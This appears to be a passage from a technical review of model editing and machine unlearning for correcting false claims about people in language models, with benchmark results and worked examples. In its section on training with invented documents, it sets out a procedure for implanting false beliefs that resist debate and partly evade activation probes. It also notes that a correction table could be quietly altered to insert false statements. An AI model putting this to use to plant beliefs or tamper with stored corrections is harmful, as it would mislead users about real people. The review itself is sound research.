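GRACE left unrelated answers unchanged but almost never applied a correction, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that it had almost no effect in some of their deletion tests. INLAY applied corrections to far more reworded questions but changed about 17% of the answers about similar subjects, even with a single row in its table. WISE scored high on all three measures on Qwen2.5 but missed more than half of the reworded questions on GPT-J. The standard test counted 141 of 147 WISE edits on GPT-J (96%) as successful, but the success rate for the same edits fell to 67% when the model answered freely. In Hossain and Kagal's experiments, the available version of WISE did not apply its edits to generated answers.

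Retrieval did worst on locality here, despite its lead on RippleEdits. An operator therefore can't pick a method from one benchmark.

### Tests in which a correction always applies

Singh set out to improve the matching decision, and a trained component seemed to help by as much as 16 percentage points on one dataset. To measure the possible improvement, Singh then tested every action the system could take on 1,689 benchmark questions: returning the stored answer, answering from retrieved text, or letting the model answer unaided. An ideal program that always chose the best action scored 78.74%, the same as a fixed rule that always used the stored correction.

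Every question asked about a fact that had just been edited, so the system never had to leave a question to the model, and a program that applied a correction every time would get top marks. The trained component had only stopped a badly tuned check from rejecting corrections that applied.

Singh then removed the relevant correction from the store for half of the questions. Rejecting every stored correction became the only right choice for 52 of the 1,689 questions, and the ideal program beat the fixed rule by 4.2 percentage points. This supports the explanation, but a benchmark with deleted entries poorly represents what people ask a chatbot.

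Current benchmarks can partly measure this decision, despite the claim that they cannot measure it at all. CounterFact's locality questions require a program to leave answers unchanged, and Singh's locality scores show INLAY's wrong matches. But those questions are about subjects other than the corrected one. When a question was about the corrected subject but a different fact, INLAY wrongly applied the correction in 97% of cases in one test, and in 67% with the relation check switched on.

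Stricter thresholds may not help. On another dataset, 18% of the matches were wrong, and raising the confidence threshold from 0.85 to 0.97 changed none of the decisions because the wrong matches also scored above 0.97. The margin check was more useful. With 400 corrections stored for GPT-2 XL, requiring the best row to lead the second-best by 0.15 raised locality from 57% to 100%.

### Wrong matches at scale

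A very low error rate can still produce a large number of wrong answers, because almost all questions to a chatbot have nothing to do with the person who complained. Suppose people ask a chatbot 100 million questions a day, 20 of them about Jane Doe, and the program recognises 18 of the 20. If it wrongly matches one in 10,000 of the other questions, it alters about 10,000 answers it should have left alone. Fewer than 0.2% of the altered answers are intended corrections.

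If each stored correction had that error rate and the errors were independent, 1,000 corrections would spoil about 9.5 million answers a day. Jane Doe's correction alone would do more harm than good by this count if the program wrongly matched more than about one question in 5.6 million. A tester would need about 17 million unrelated questions without a wrong match to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below this limit. A perfect result on 1,689 questions would show only that the rate is below about one in 560.

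An operator can remove most of these errors by first checking whether the question contains the person's name. The program would then miss questions that misspell the name or use a description instead, such as "the court reporter from Tübingen", and the remaining errors would mainly affect people with the same name.

The harm also depends on what the program does after a wrong match. With retrieval, the model may still ignore a record about the wrong Jane Doe. But INLAY uses the stored answer regardless of what the model computed, and the user sees no sign of the error.

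### Taking a correction out again

An operator can remove a correction from INLAY by deleting one row, or from SERAC's list or a retrieval collection by deleting one record. Adding a row takes 5 to 15 milliseconds. Corrections in separate rows cannot damage each other, which avoids the gradual collapse that follows many weight edits. Removing a correction from WISE is harder because its corrections share one matrix.

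Because the table is easy to change, someone with access to it could quickly insert a false statement about a person, and the change might go unnoticed without a log. Singh therefore recommends protecting the table as strictly as the model's weights.

Singh also suggests that such a table could help companies meet legal duties to delete data, since a deleted row leaves no trace in the weights. This works for information that was only ever in the table, but what the model learned in training stays in the weights. The row itself also holds personal data, because it connects a name with a fact. If Jane Doe had the operator delete her row, the model would go back to its old answer.

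## Can these methods delete information rather than replace it?

Filters, steering and even weight edits can change an answer while leaving what the model learned in place. Machine unlearning has the more ambitious aim of making the model behave as if it had never seen the data.

### The retrained model as the ideal

The obvious way to delete information is to remove the forget set (the data to be forgotten) from the training data and train a new model from scratch. The new model can't have learned anything from texts it never processed, so researchers use it as the standard for judging other deletion methods. Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* that, in the strongest case, the unlearned model is statistically indistinguishable from the retrained one. Achieving this match is often impossible in practice, so researchers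 usually settle for similar outputs.

Exact methods do retrain, but with less computation. An operator divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines their answers, for example by a vote. To remove a text, the operator retrains only the model trained on it. With 20 parts, removing the data of a private person who appears in one news article would take about a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining, while removing the data of a politician who appears in all 20 parts would take as much as starting again. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) calls such methods impractical for language models because the models and their training data are so large. Most research therefore concerns approximate methods, which alter the finished model.

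Both kinds of method need a forget set. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as every training text that contains the person's name, and acknowledges that this misses texts that refer to the person indirectly. This definition would also include texts about other people with the same name.

Even a model perfectly retrained without a person's data may make false statements about them. In an example from *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), the original model answered a question about an invented author exactly as in its training data, while a model retrained without the author gave a plausible alternative. The paper's own method, PINT, imitates the retrained model's behaviour. This counts as successful deletion by the usual definition, but if the author were real, the model would have replaced a true statement about them with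 an invented one. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, consider unlearning poorly suited to invented claims, such as the one about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, because there is no particular training example to remove.

### Gradient ascent

The simplest approximate method runs training in reverse. Training normally lowers the loss, which here is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the true answer, averaged over its tokens. Gradient ascent changes the weights *w* in the direction that raises the average loss L on the forget set, in steps of size η:

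*w* → *w* + η∇L

The method has no natural stopping point. A token with probability *p* adds −log *p* to the loss, which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The derivative of this loss with respect to the token's score is −(1 − *p*), so each step pushes the score down in proportion to 1 − *p*. As the fact disappears, the push grows from 0.1 at a probability of 90% to 0.99 at 1%, and it keeps changing weights that the model also uses for other answers. In *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (2025), removing a single fictional author this way cut a model's accuracy on general knowledge from 83% to 22%.

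Several variants of gradient ascent are designed to limit the damage. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set. KL minimisation penalises changes to the model's predictions on the retain set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes smaller updates against an answer once it has become improbable. None of them reverses the original training. According to Shankar and colleagues, gradient ascent starts a new course of training that leaves the model's underlying representations largely intact, and no family of methods they reviewed produces the equivalent of a retrained model.

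### Tests with invented authors and famous people

Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one requires doing the retraining. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) makes this practical by using 200 fictional authors. The researchers had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each one and fine-tuned two small models on them. The task is to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The reference is a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors, which takes little compute.

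The test of forgetting uses a truth ratio for each question:

R = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a reworded true answer

If the wrong answers have an average probability of 0.1 and the true one has 0.4, after adjusting for answer length, R is 0.25. A model that knows nothing about the author should usually have a ratio closer to 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the reference model. A p-value above 0.05 counts as a pass, because the test has not detected a difference between the two sets of ratios. A separate utility score combines nine measurements on the retained authors, real authors and general facts.

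The four methods that Maini and colleagues tested did badly. When they tried to remove only two authors from Llama 2 7B, the p-value on the forgetting test never exceeded 0.01, so no model passed. With more authors to remove, some models passed but became unusable. One answered a question about an author's career plans with "running running running". Maini and colleagues warn that a model that produces gibberish can pass the test, since it may assign equally low probabilities to true and false answers, so the forgetting score means little without the utility score.

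Using invented people makes the test cleaner, because the researchers know exactly where the model learned each fact, but also less realistic. The models saw the invented authors five times, in tidy questions and answers, shortly before the deletion. Facts about a real person usually come from pretraining and may be scattered over many differently worded texts. Maini and colleagues argue that the invented authors resemble a private individual with a single mention on Wikipedia, who needs erasure more than a president does. The comparison is reasonable for the amount of exposure, but in TOFU the operator also has a complete forget set, which nobody would have for a real person.

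*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) instead uses 200 of the world's most famous people. The benchmark supplies only a person's name, and the original model writes the texts about that person that serve as the forget set. After Stephen King is removed, the model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film. The benchmark has no retrained reference model, because retraining Llama 3 without the text about King would be expensive.

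Gradient ascent worked better with texts the model had written itself than with Wikipedia pages. Forgetting was about the same, but the model scored 79 out of 100 on related subjects with its own texts and 68 with the Wikipedia pages. The model's own texts could also contain its false claims about a person, so an operator might be able to use them to remove an invented story that has no source in the training data. RWKU does not test this, because all its questions are about true facts.

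### What should the model answer instead?

Model editing needs an edit target, so it can imitate deletion if the target contains no information. Li and colleagues used refusals as targets, and Hossain and Kagal tried three other kinds. The table shows how each would answer a question about the genre of Carmen Montenegro, an invented author of historical fiction:

| Target | Example | Drawback for a real person |
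|---|---|---|
| Dummy word | "dummy" | The answer is useless |
| Wrong answer | She writes science fiction | The answer is a new false statement |
| Avoidant answer | No information about her, but Agatha Christie wrote mysteries | The answer wanders off the subject |
| Tailored refusal | Sorry, I don't know which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in | The refusal can repeat a false assumption in the question |

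TOFU's questions are about fictional authors, so a wrong answer harms nobody and there is no reason to penalise it. A wrong answer about a real person replaces one accuracy problem with another. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) argues that an invented substitute misleads users more than an admission of uncertainty. Training a model to give invented answers can also affect its answers about other subjects. When Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to prefer made-up descriptions of the person they were removing, its score on a general trivia test fell from 53.5 to 25.8. Gradient ascent and NPO don't train the model towards a wrong answer, but models trained with them also tended to answer incorrectly about the person.

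Refusals are safer but need careful wording. For example, the reply "I don't know which crime Jane Doe committed" still implies that she committed one. TOFU's stock refusals include "That hasn't been included in my training data", which would be untrue after a deletion. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) uses similar stock phrases and adds polite refusals that refer to the question.

A model can also learn to refuse without losing the fact. When Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to answer "I do not know the answer", its score on direct questions about the person fell from 76.4 to 13.4. But its score on filling in a missing word in sentences from the person's Wikipedia page fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. *Unlearners Can Lie* similarly found that such training mostly teaches a superficial link between certain questions and the words "I don't know".

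Some newer methods target the model's internal state rather than a particular reply. The sparse-autoencoder study shifts the activations for a known person towards those for unknown people. *Unlearners Can Lie* shifts them towards a state of refusal, so that the model still declines if the user asks again. Making a person unknown is enough if the model declines questions about unknown people, but a model that tends to answer anyway, like Qwen3-1.7B, would probably invent details.

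### Two studies of editing as deletion

Hossain and Kagal removed 20 TOFU authors from Llama 2 7B, with one edit for each of 400 questions:

| Method and target | p-value for forgetting | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, never trained on the 20 authors | 1 | 0.614 |
| ROME, dummy word | 0.121 (pass) | 0.153 |
| IKE, wrong answer | 0.249 (pass) | 0.473 |
| IKE, avoidant answer | below 0.001 | 0.452 |
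| WISE, wrong answer | below 0.001 | 0.603 |
| Gradient difference | below 0.001 | 0.589 |

ROME and IKE both passed the test for forgetting, but neither result amounts to deletion. After the ROME edits, the model answered the question about Montenegro's genre by repeating "dummy", which no retrained model would do. It passed because the test measures only the relative probabilities of true and false answers. It had also lost most of its ability to answer questions about real authors. IKE passed without changing any weights, since it only adds text to the prompt. The model edited with WISE kept its utility but did not forget, partly because the edits did not affect generated answers.

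ROME left the model producing gibberish when it was used with the longer targets (the wrong and avoidant answers). An operator who wants a polite, informative refusal would therefore need a different method.

Li and colleagues got better results with facts from pretraining. They chose 40 of TOFU's 217 questions about the real world and measured how many words of the true answer appeared in the model's answer. Before any change, the overlap was 0.82 for Llama 2 7B. A good method should bring it close to zero for the forgotten facts and leave it high for the others:

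| Method | Llama 2 7B, forgotten | Llama 2 7B, retained | Llama 3.1 8B, forgotten | Llama 3.1 8B, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | – | – |

On Llama 2, AlphaEdit best balanced removing the 40 facts with keeping the model's other knowledge. Gradient ascent and ROME removed the facts along with nearly everything else. However, the measure counts a fact as forgotten whenever the answer lacks the right words, and AlphaEdit sometimes produced strange tokens instead of a refusal. Li and colleagues therefore had the model write its own refusal for each question before the edit. Twenty raters found that these refusals fitted the questions better.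 They also found AlphaEdit's answers more trustworthy than before, but WISE's slightly less so.

ROME's failure was partly avoidable. Many questions can share the same refusal, so Li and colleagues merged each group of five questions into one edit, reducing 80 edits to 16. They added the overlap on retained facts to one minus the overlap on forgotten facts, so a perfect result would be 2 and a useless one about 1. With merged questions, ROME scored 1.62, almost as high as AlphaEdit's 1.64. Merging works only for deletion, because corrections need different answers.

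These studies are good evidence that particular methods can fail, but weak evidence of how well any of them would work in a current chatbot. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the results changed even between it and Llama 3.1. On Llama 3.1, AlphaEdit left about half of the words in the answers it was meant to remove, and gradient difference stopped working altogether. The type of knowledge matters too. On facts from invented contracts that Llama 2 had learned in fine-tuning, AlphaEdit cut the overlap for facts it was meant to keep from 1.0 to 0.25.

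### Larger models and repeated requests

*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) still found a conflict between forgetting and retaining. It tested standard methods on Llama 3.1 8B, which initially scored about 50% on both the forget set and the retain set. Gradient difference lowered the forget score by only 6.3 percentage points and the retain score by 1.5. NPO lowered the forget score by 22.9 points, but it also lowered the retain score by 15.8.

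*Forget What Comes Next* reports the most encouraging result for a large model. PINT brought Llama 3 70B's accuracy close to chance on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, while lowering the model's general-knowledge score on MMLU by only 0.2 points. But cybersecurity is a broad subject that is fairly distinct from the rest of what the model knows, so the result may not carry over to removing one person while keeping what the model knows about similar people.

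*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found that exact reproduction of the target texts grew with the number of weights N roughly as N^0.27, and recall in other wordings as N^0.11. A model ten times larger would thus score about 1.9 times as high on exact reproduction and 1.3 times as high on recall in other wordings. But unlearning worked about equally well at all sizes, and the larger models kept more of their other abilities.

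Studies of models that also process images are less consistent. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) found it harder to make a model with 13 billion weights forget people than a version with 7 billion. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) used the same two sizes and found that gradient ascent barely worked on the smaller model and worked better on the larger one, but with heavy losses elsewhere. The study concludes that the effect of size does not carry over from one model design to another.

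Repeated deletion requests damage a model, as repeated edits do. In *FIT to Forget* (2026), 300 successive deletions by gradient ascent reduced Llama 2 7B's MMLU score to 27%, compared with 47% for the reference model and the 25% expected from guessing. Adding training on retained data kept the score at 41%. Removing many people at once does not avoid the problem, since Jin and colleagues found that gradient ascent began to ruin Llama 3 8B at 30 people.

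### Removing a whole person

Erasing everything about a person from a model is harder than removing one fact, because the operator also has to cover facts that nobody listed. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) notes earlier findings that many methods meant for this task still behave as if they were removing individual facts, and that their success depends heavily on the quality of the forget set.

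*Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026) adapts model editing to this task. Separate edits for facts about one person can change the weights in conflicting ways and leave some facts in place. The paper's method, CAE, takes facts about the person from Wikidata, turns them into sentences and rewords them. For each sentence, it searches for a change in activations that makes the model answer "Unknown", penalizing differences between the changes. It then writes these changes into the weights with much the same formula as MEMIT.

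They removed 100 of RWKU's famous people from Llama 3 8B, one at a time and each from a fresh copy. The scores measure overlap with the true answers, out of 100:

| Method | Questions about the person (lower is better) | Questions about related subjects (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| Instruction in the prompt to act as if it had forgotten | 12.8 | 55.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 |
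| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.1 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 |
| CAE | 15.9 | 72.2 |

CAE removed the most information of any method that changes the weights, but it also damaged related knowledge more than MEMIT did. AlphaEdit, which did best on single facts in Llama 2, left most of the information about a whole person accessible. In a smaller comparison with ten people, CAE lowered the score on related subjects from 87.6 to 53.5, while a version of NPO strengthened with adversarial training removed nearly as much information and left the score at 63.4. Han and colleagues' claim that CAE offers the best balance therefore depends on how much importance one gives to forgetting. CAE also worked less well when a question did not mention the person's name.

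For private people without a Wikidata entry, CAE would need another source of facts. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) has the model list what it associates with the person and then removes those statements. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) tries to weaken the model's internal representation of the person instead of individual answers. It reports that its method suppressed the answers, weakened that representation and preserved the model's other abilities on most of the standard models tested, while none of the existing methods it compared did all three.

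Many people would not want a model to forget everything about them. *FAME* (2025) points out that someone may want a model to forget their contact details or employment history but keep other facts, and that most benchmarks, including TOFU, cannot test partial deletion. Deleting everything the model had learned about the journalist Martin Bernklau would have hidden his work, much as Microsoft's block on his name did.

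## Does a correction hold in other wordings, in what follows from it, and for people who share the name?

Anna Weber is an invented court reporter. She covered a trial over fraudulent harbour contracts, in which the court convicted a businessman called Paul Krug. A language model now states that the court convicted Weber. The operator edits the model so that the prompt "Anna Weber's part in the harbour fraud trial was that of a" continues with "reporter". For the correction to hold in ordinary use, many other answers have to be right as well:

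| Question | Right answer after the correction |
|---|---|
| What did Anna Weber have to do with the harbour fraud? | She reported on the trial |
| Is it true that Anna Weber committed fraud? | No |
| Who was convicted of the harbour fraud? | Paul Krug |
| Has Anna Weber been in prison or lost her press licence? | No |
| Write a biography of Anna Weber | A text with no conviction, prison or lost licence in it |
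| Wurde Anna Weber wegen Betrugs verurteilt? (the accusation in German) | Nein |
| Who is A. Weber, the court reporter? | The same journalist |
| Who is Anna Weber, the dentist? | Whatever the model answered before |

### The same fact, asked differently

Simple rewording defeats many edits, as the KLOD tests showed, and yes/no questions are a problem too. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) asked edited models whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true. Every method did much worse on these questions than on ones whose answer was the edit target. The two tasks are about equally hard, so the edits may have taught the models to produce certain words without changing how they use the fact. An employer checking up on Weber could easily ask a yes/no question.

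The reverse question, "Who was convicted of the harbour fraud?", poses a different problem because ROME ties the new value to Weber's name, which the question doesn't contain. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) notes that all editing algorithms have this weakness, which researchers call the reversal curse. Putting the new fact in the prompt helps only partly. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) tested this on Llama 3 8B with the IKE method. The model answered nearly 50% of 1,000 reverse questions correctly and went back to the old fact in most of the other cases.

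Some newer language models fill in missing words in any order and can use the text on both sides of a gap. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an edit fitted to one key may still have no effect on the reverse question in these models. The paper's remedy is to store keys from both sides of the same statement. For Weber, that would mean a second edit tied to the harbour fraud, with Paul Krug as its target. The operator would have to know who the real culprit was, and couldn't learn this from a complaint about an invented crime.

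### Prison, the lost licence and other consequences

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced RippleEdits, the benchmark on which retrieval did better than weight editing, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They took facts from Wikidata and wrote rules for what else should change after each edit. After an edit that gives Prince a new sibling, for example, the model should also name that person when asked for the siblings of the founder of Prince's record label. Other questions check facts that should stay the same, such as who Prince's mother is.

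The scores cover only edits that had succeeded and questions about facts the model knew beforehand. Even so, the editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% correct, depending on the model and the set of facts. On GPT-2 XL, ROME got 26.5% of the logical implications right, about 38% of the two-step questions, and 37.6% of the questions about other facts that should have stayed the same. ROME did better on larger models. On LLaMA, an early model from Meta, starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points.

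The implications of an edit seem to hold less often when the subject is well known. After ROME edits, GPT-J got 53.8% of the implications right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, which have more facts connected to them. A private person like Weber may therefore be an easier case than a politician. Cohen and colleagues looked at 200 cases where the implications failed after ROME edits on LLaMA. The model gave its old answer in 20.5% of them, avoided answering in 45%, and produced something wrong or irrelevant in 34.5%. An edit could therefore remove the prison sentence from the model's answers about Weber but introduce a different false detail.

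The problem persists in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested it after a long sequence of AlphaEdit edits, using another model to judge its freely generated answers. Llama gave the new answer to 69% of the edited questions, but correctly answered only 9% of the questions about consequences, reverse relations and other names for the subject.

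The operator could correct the prison sentence and the licence with separate edits. Most tests reveal little about how well several edits to one person work, because they edit only one relation per subject, as *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) points out. *EAMET* (2025) made 10,000 edits at once and found that most methods became less effective as the number of facts per subject rose, though its own method stayed stable. The operator also has to find every fact that implies the conviction. *ThinkEval* (2025) tests whether a model can work out a removed fact step by step from the related facts that remain. If the model still places Weber in a prison from 2019 to 2021, it can infer that a court convicted her without the edited fact.

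Questions with several steps often mix edited and unedited facts. In MQuAKE, a 2023 benchmark of such questions, Singh counted 277 chains out of 354 with exactly one edited fact. The first version of Singh's system looked for a stored correction at every step and stopped when it found none. It answered 5% correctly, compared with 22.5% for answering in one go. When the model answered the unedited steps itself, accuracy rose to 47.5%. Weight edits designed for such chains may do better than older ones. *ACE* (2025) reports evidence from a model's activations that ACE's edits affect the intermediate steps as well as the final word.

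### A whole biography

Users often ask for more than one fact. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) had edited models write two articles, one about the subject of the edit and one about something closely related. When the edit made a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, for instance, the second article was about the park next to the tower. For Weber, the second article might be about the harbour fraud trial.

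Student raters compared articles from Llama 2 7B for 12 edits. They rated articles written after ROME edits below the unedited model's on almost everything except reflecting the edit and staying on topic. In a larger automatic evaluation, ROME and MEMIT caused more errors in facts outside the edit than the other methods did. Scores on the usual short tests had little or no correlation with article quality, so a good score is poor evidence that Weber's biography will be right.

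Methods designed for longer text have appeared since. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) requires a new fact to hold throughout a long text, and tests this on Wikipedia biographies. *AnyEdit* (2025) argues that scores designed for single facts are not enough for long answers. Its successor, *AnyEdit++* (2026), reports clearly better results on text that has to stay consistent than the methods it was compared with, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. However, these methods start from a long target text, and their main scores measure how closely the output matches it. A model could reproduce Weber's corrected biography well and still mention the conviction in an article about the trial.

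### Other languages

A correction made in English may not work for someone who asks in German or Chinese. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited Llama 3.1 8B in English and tested the same facts in other languages. With AlphaEdit on CounterFact, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 97% of cases in English and 90% in German, but only 54–59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. ROME's edits, however, scored higher in German than in English.

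The algebra of ROME explains part of the gap. Let *k*₁ be the key for Weber's name in English and *r*₁ the change that the edit makes there. If the key in another language is *k*₂, the edit changes the output for that key by α*r*₁, where

α = *k*₁ᵀC⁻¹*k*₂ / *k*₁ᵀC⁻¹*k*₁

This is the same overlap that carried 80% of one person's correction over to a similar person in the earlier example. α peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu.

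Even a large α isn't enough, because the change needed in the other language, *r*₂, may point in a different direction. The remaining gap is *r*₂ − α*r*₁. Verma and colleagues split *r*₂ into a part parallel to *r*₁, which is γ*r*₁, and a part at right angles to it, *r*⊥:

‖*r*₂ − α*r*₁‖² / ‖*r*₁‖² = (γ − α)² + ‖*r*⊥‖² / ‖*r*₁‖²

Suppose the English edit makes the change (2, 0), German needs (1, 1), and α is 0.4. Then γ is 0.5, and the gap is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26. Raising α to 0.5 would remove only the 0.01, because the 0.25 comes from the part at right angles. That part was also the main obstacle in the experiments. Training the model to give the same fact similar activations in different languages increased α considerably but improved the edits only partly. It also made the model somewhat worse at other tasks.

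*CLM-Bench* (Hu, Zhou and Xiao, 2026) found a similar separation with 1,010 facts written in Chinese and translated into English. After 1,000 MEMIT edits in Chinese, Llama 3 8B scored 63% on the edited questions in Chinese and 20% in English. The 20% may not reflect any transfer, because a related method, PMET, scored about 20% in English even when the edits were in English. Editing each fact in both languages gave 63% in Chinese and 73% in English.

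*Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that edits made with its method can carry over to languages in which the model was never edited. One of its examples is an English edit about where the astronomer Carl Sagan worked, followed by a question in Spanish. An operator would be safer editing in every language that matters, but covering the EU's 24 official languages would take up to 24 edits for each false claim.

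### Answers after long reasoning or a web search

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives the old fact more chances to return. Ren and colleagues made single edits to a reasoning version of Llama 8B, trained on output from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They compared the results with SCR, a retrieval method that leaves the weights alone:

| | Edited question | Reworded question | Consequences, reverse relations and other names |
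|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| ROME | 36% | 42% | 18% |
| AlphaEdit | 43% | 24% | 9% |
| Retrieval (SCR) | 85% | 84% | 42% |

The edited models often produced the right next word but then returned to the outdated fact as they reasoned. Sometimes they invented a plausible explanation that kept the reasoning coherent. For example, a model edited to call Weber a reporter might bring up the conviction while reasoning and make up a story in which she became a reporter after prison.

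*CRANE* (2026) describes a similar failure in reasoning models that also process images. When an edit contradicted the image, the model could reject the new fact in its reasoning even though the edit had been stored correctly. Weber's correction may likewise contradict other text that the model processes.

Web search can supply such text. There is little direct evidence on edited models that search the web, but in the experiments above, a fact placed in the prompt usually had more influence than one written into the weights. If a search returns a page that repeats the accusation, the page could well outweigh the edit. An accurate page could also correct the answer without any edit, as a broadcaster's report did for Martin Bernklau. Testers should ask the question with search on and with search off.

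### Training on invented documents

Fine-tuning on synthetic documents spreads the new fact much more widely than changing a single answer does. The operator trains the model on thousands of invented texts written as if the fact were already known. In Weber's case, these could include court reports under her name, interviews about covering the trial, and minutes of a press association that mention her work.

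Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the following procedure:

1. They wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true, with background and consequences.
2. A language model proposed types of document, then ideas for each type, and then wrote and revised the documents.
3. They mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned the model on all of them.

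Each invented document also began with a marker that the model did not learn to predict. Without the marker and the ordinary web pages, the model mentioned the new fact in answers to unrelated questions.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a fact implanted this way behaves like one learned in pretraining, a property they call belief depth. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared three methods: the invented documents, AlphaEdit, and the most convincing of 20 system prompts. The facts ranged from fairly plausible news to a false law of gravity. One was about a real person, the golfer Dustin Johnson, who had supposedly turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022.

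Slocum and colleagues tested how far each fact spread by giving the models practical tasks, asking about the fact's consequences, and having them estimate quantities that depended on it. Models trained on the documents used the new fact in most of these tests, as did models with the system prompt. AlphaEdit often changed one aspect of a fact without producing a coherent whole, and the researchers had to break a complex story into single-sentence claims to use the method on it at all.

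Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. The models often abandoned the fact when it came from the system prompt, but mostly kept it after training on documents, except when it contradicted basic knowledge. In Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning did not consistently weaken six implanted facts.

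Tests on the model's activations gave more mixed results. A simple classifier trained to separate true from false statements classified most of the implanted facts as true. A stricter classifier, also trained on other implanted facts, still identified most of the false ones. It missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five in the same category as the claim about Johnson.

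These results are promising for Weber, because her correction is plausible and, unlike the facts in the main experiments, true. But 40,000 invented documents about a real person would contain many invented details. The trained models had learned such details too, since they cited them in the debates to defend the false facts. A model might stop attributing the conviction to Weber but start attributing a false employer or a made-up quotation to her. The method also needs far more computation than an edit. At the earlier rate of 4,700 corrections a month, an operator would have to generate 188 million documents every month.

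### Namesakes, nicknames and descriptions

The form "person, relation, value" doesn't identify which Anna Weber the edit is about. With ROME, a dentist with the same name may have almost the same key as the reporter and so receive nearly the whole correction. A description in the question can affect the key only if it comes before the name, as in "the dentist Anna Weber" but not "Anna Weber, the dentist". Later layers may still use the description in either position, but by then the edit has already changed the activations at the name.

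No published experiment seems to have edited a fact about one person in a text-only model and then tested the model on someone else with exactly the same name. The closest evidence is indirect. *PersonaEdit* (2026) cites earlier findings that edits to facts with similar subjects can interfere with each other. *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) studied edits that change who or what a model identifies in a picture. The edited models tended to link the old name to the new one instead of linking the picture to the new name, and so confused the two identities. Existing benchmarks largely missed this.

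The gap in testing matters because shared names are common. English Wikipedia has more than 20 entries for people and things called Michael Jackson, according to *Namesakes* (2021). That dataset contains 58,862 mentions of 4,148 people and other subjects with ambiguous names. It was built to test whether software can match a mention to the right entry, but researchers could adapt it to test edits. *GPTKB Studio* (2026), a tool built on the GPTKB 2.0 method, distinguishes namesakes by adding a description to the name in its questions. An operator could also use a description when making an edit, such as "the court reporter Anna Weber", but the edit might then not change answers to questions that give only her name.

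An edit can also fail when a question uses another name for the same person. The evidence here is better than for namesakes. In RippleEdits, edited models gave the new answer to at least 86.8% of the questions that used another name for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson" for Prince. But those names came from Wikidata, and a question counted only if the model already knew the original fact under the other name. A model may never have linked "A. Weber" or a nickname to Anna Weber. A description such as "the reporter who covered the harbour fraud" contains no part of her name, so the edit affects the answer only if the model first identifies her from the description.

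Small differences in spelling can matter because they change how a name is split into tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, examined 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register and the tokenizers of 12 language models. "Emily" can be a single token while "Emilee" is two. Only 23,095 names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were a single token in all 12. Among common names, 47.2% of those associated with white Americans were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of those associated with Black Americans. The models' activations also differed between otherwise similar names. Nayeem and Rafiei did not test edits, so it is unknown whether corrections work less well for people whose names are split into several tokens.

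### Which errors fit a single-fact edit?

A single-fact edit keeps the person and the relation and replaces the value. The table tries to write each of Magnussen and Böhme's eight kinds of error in this form, using their examples except for Weber's:

| Kind | Correction | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Alice lives in Cambridge, Massachusetts, not in the UK | Good: replace the place |
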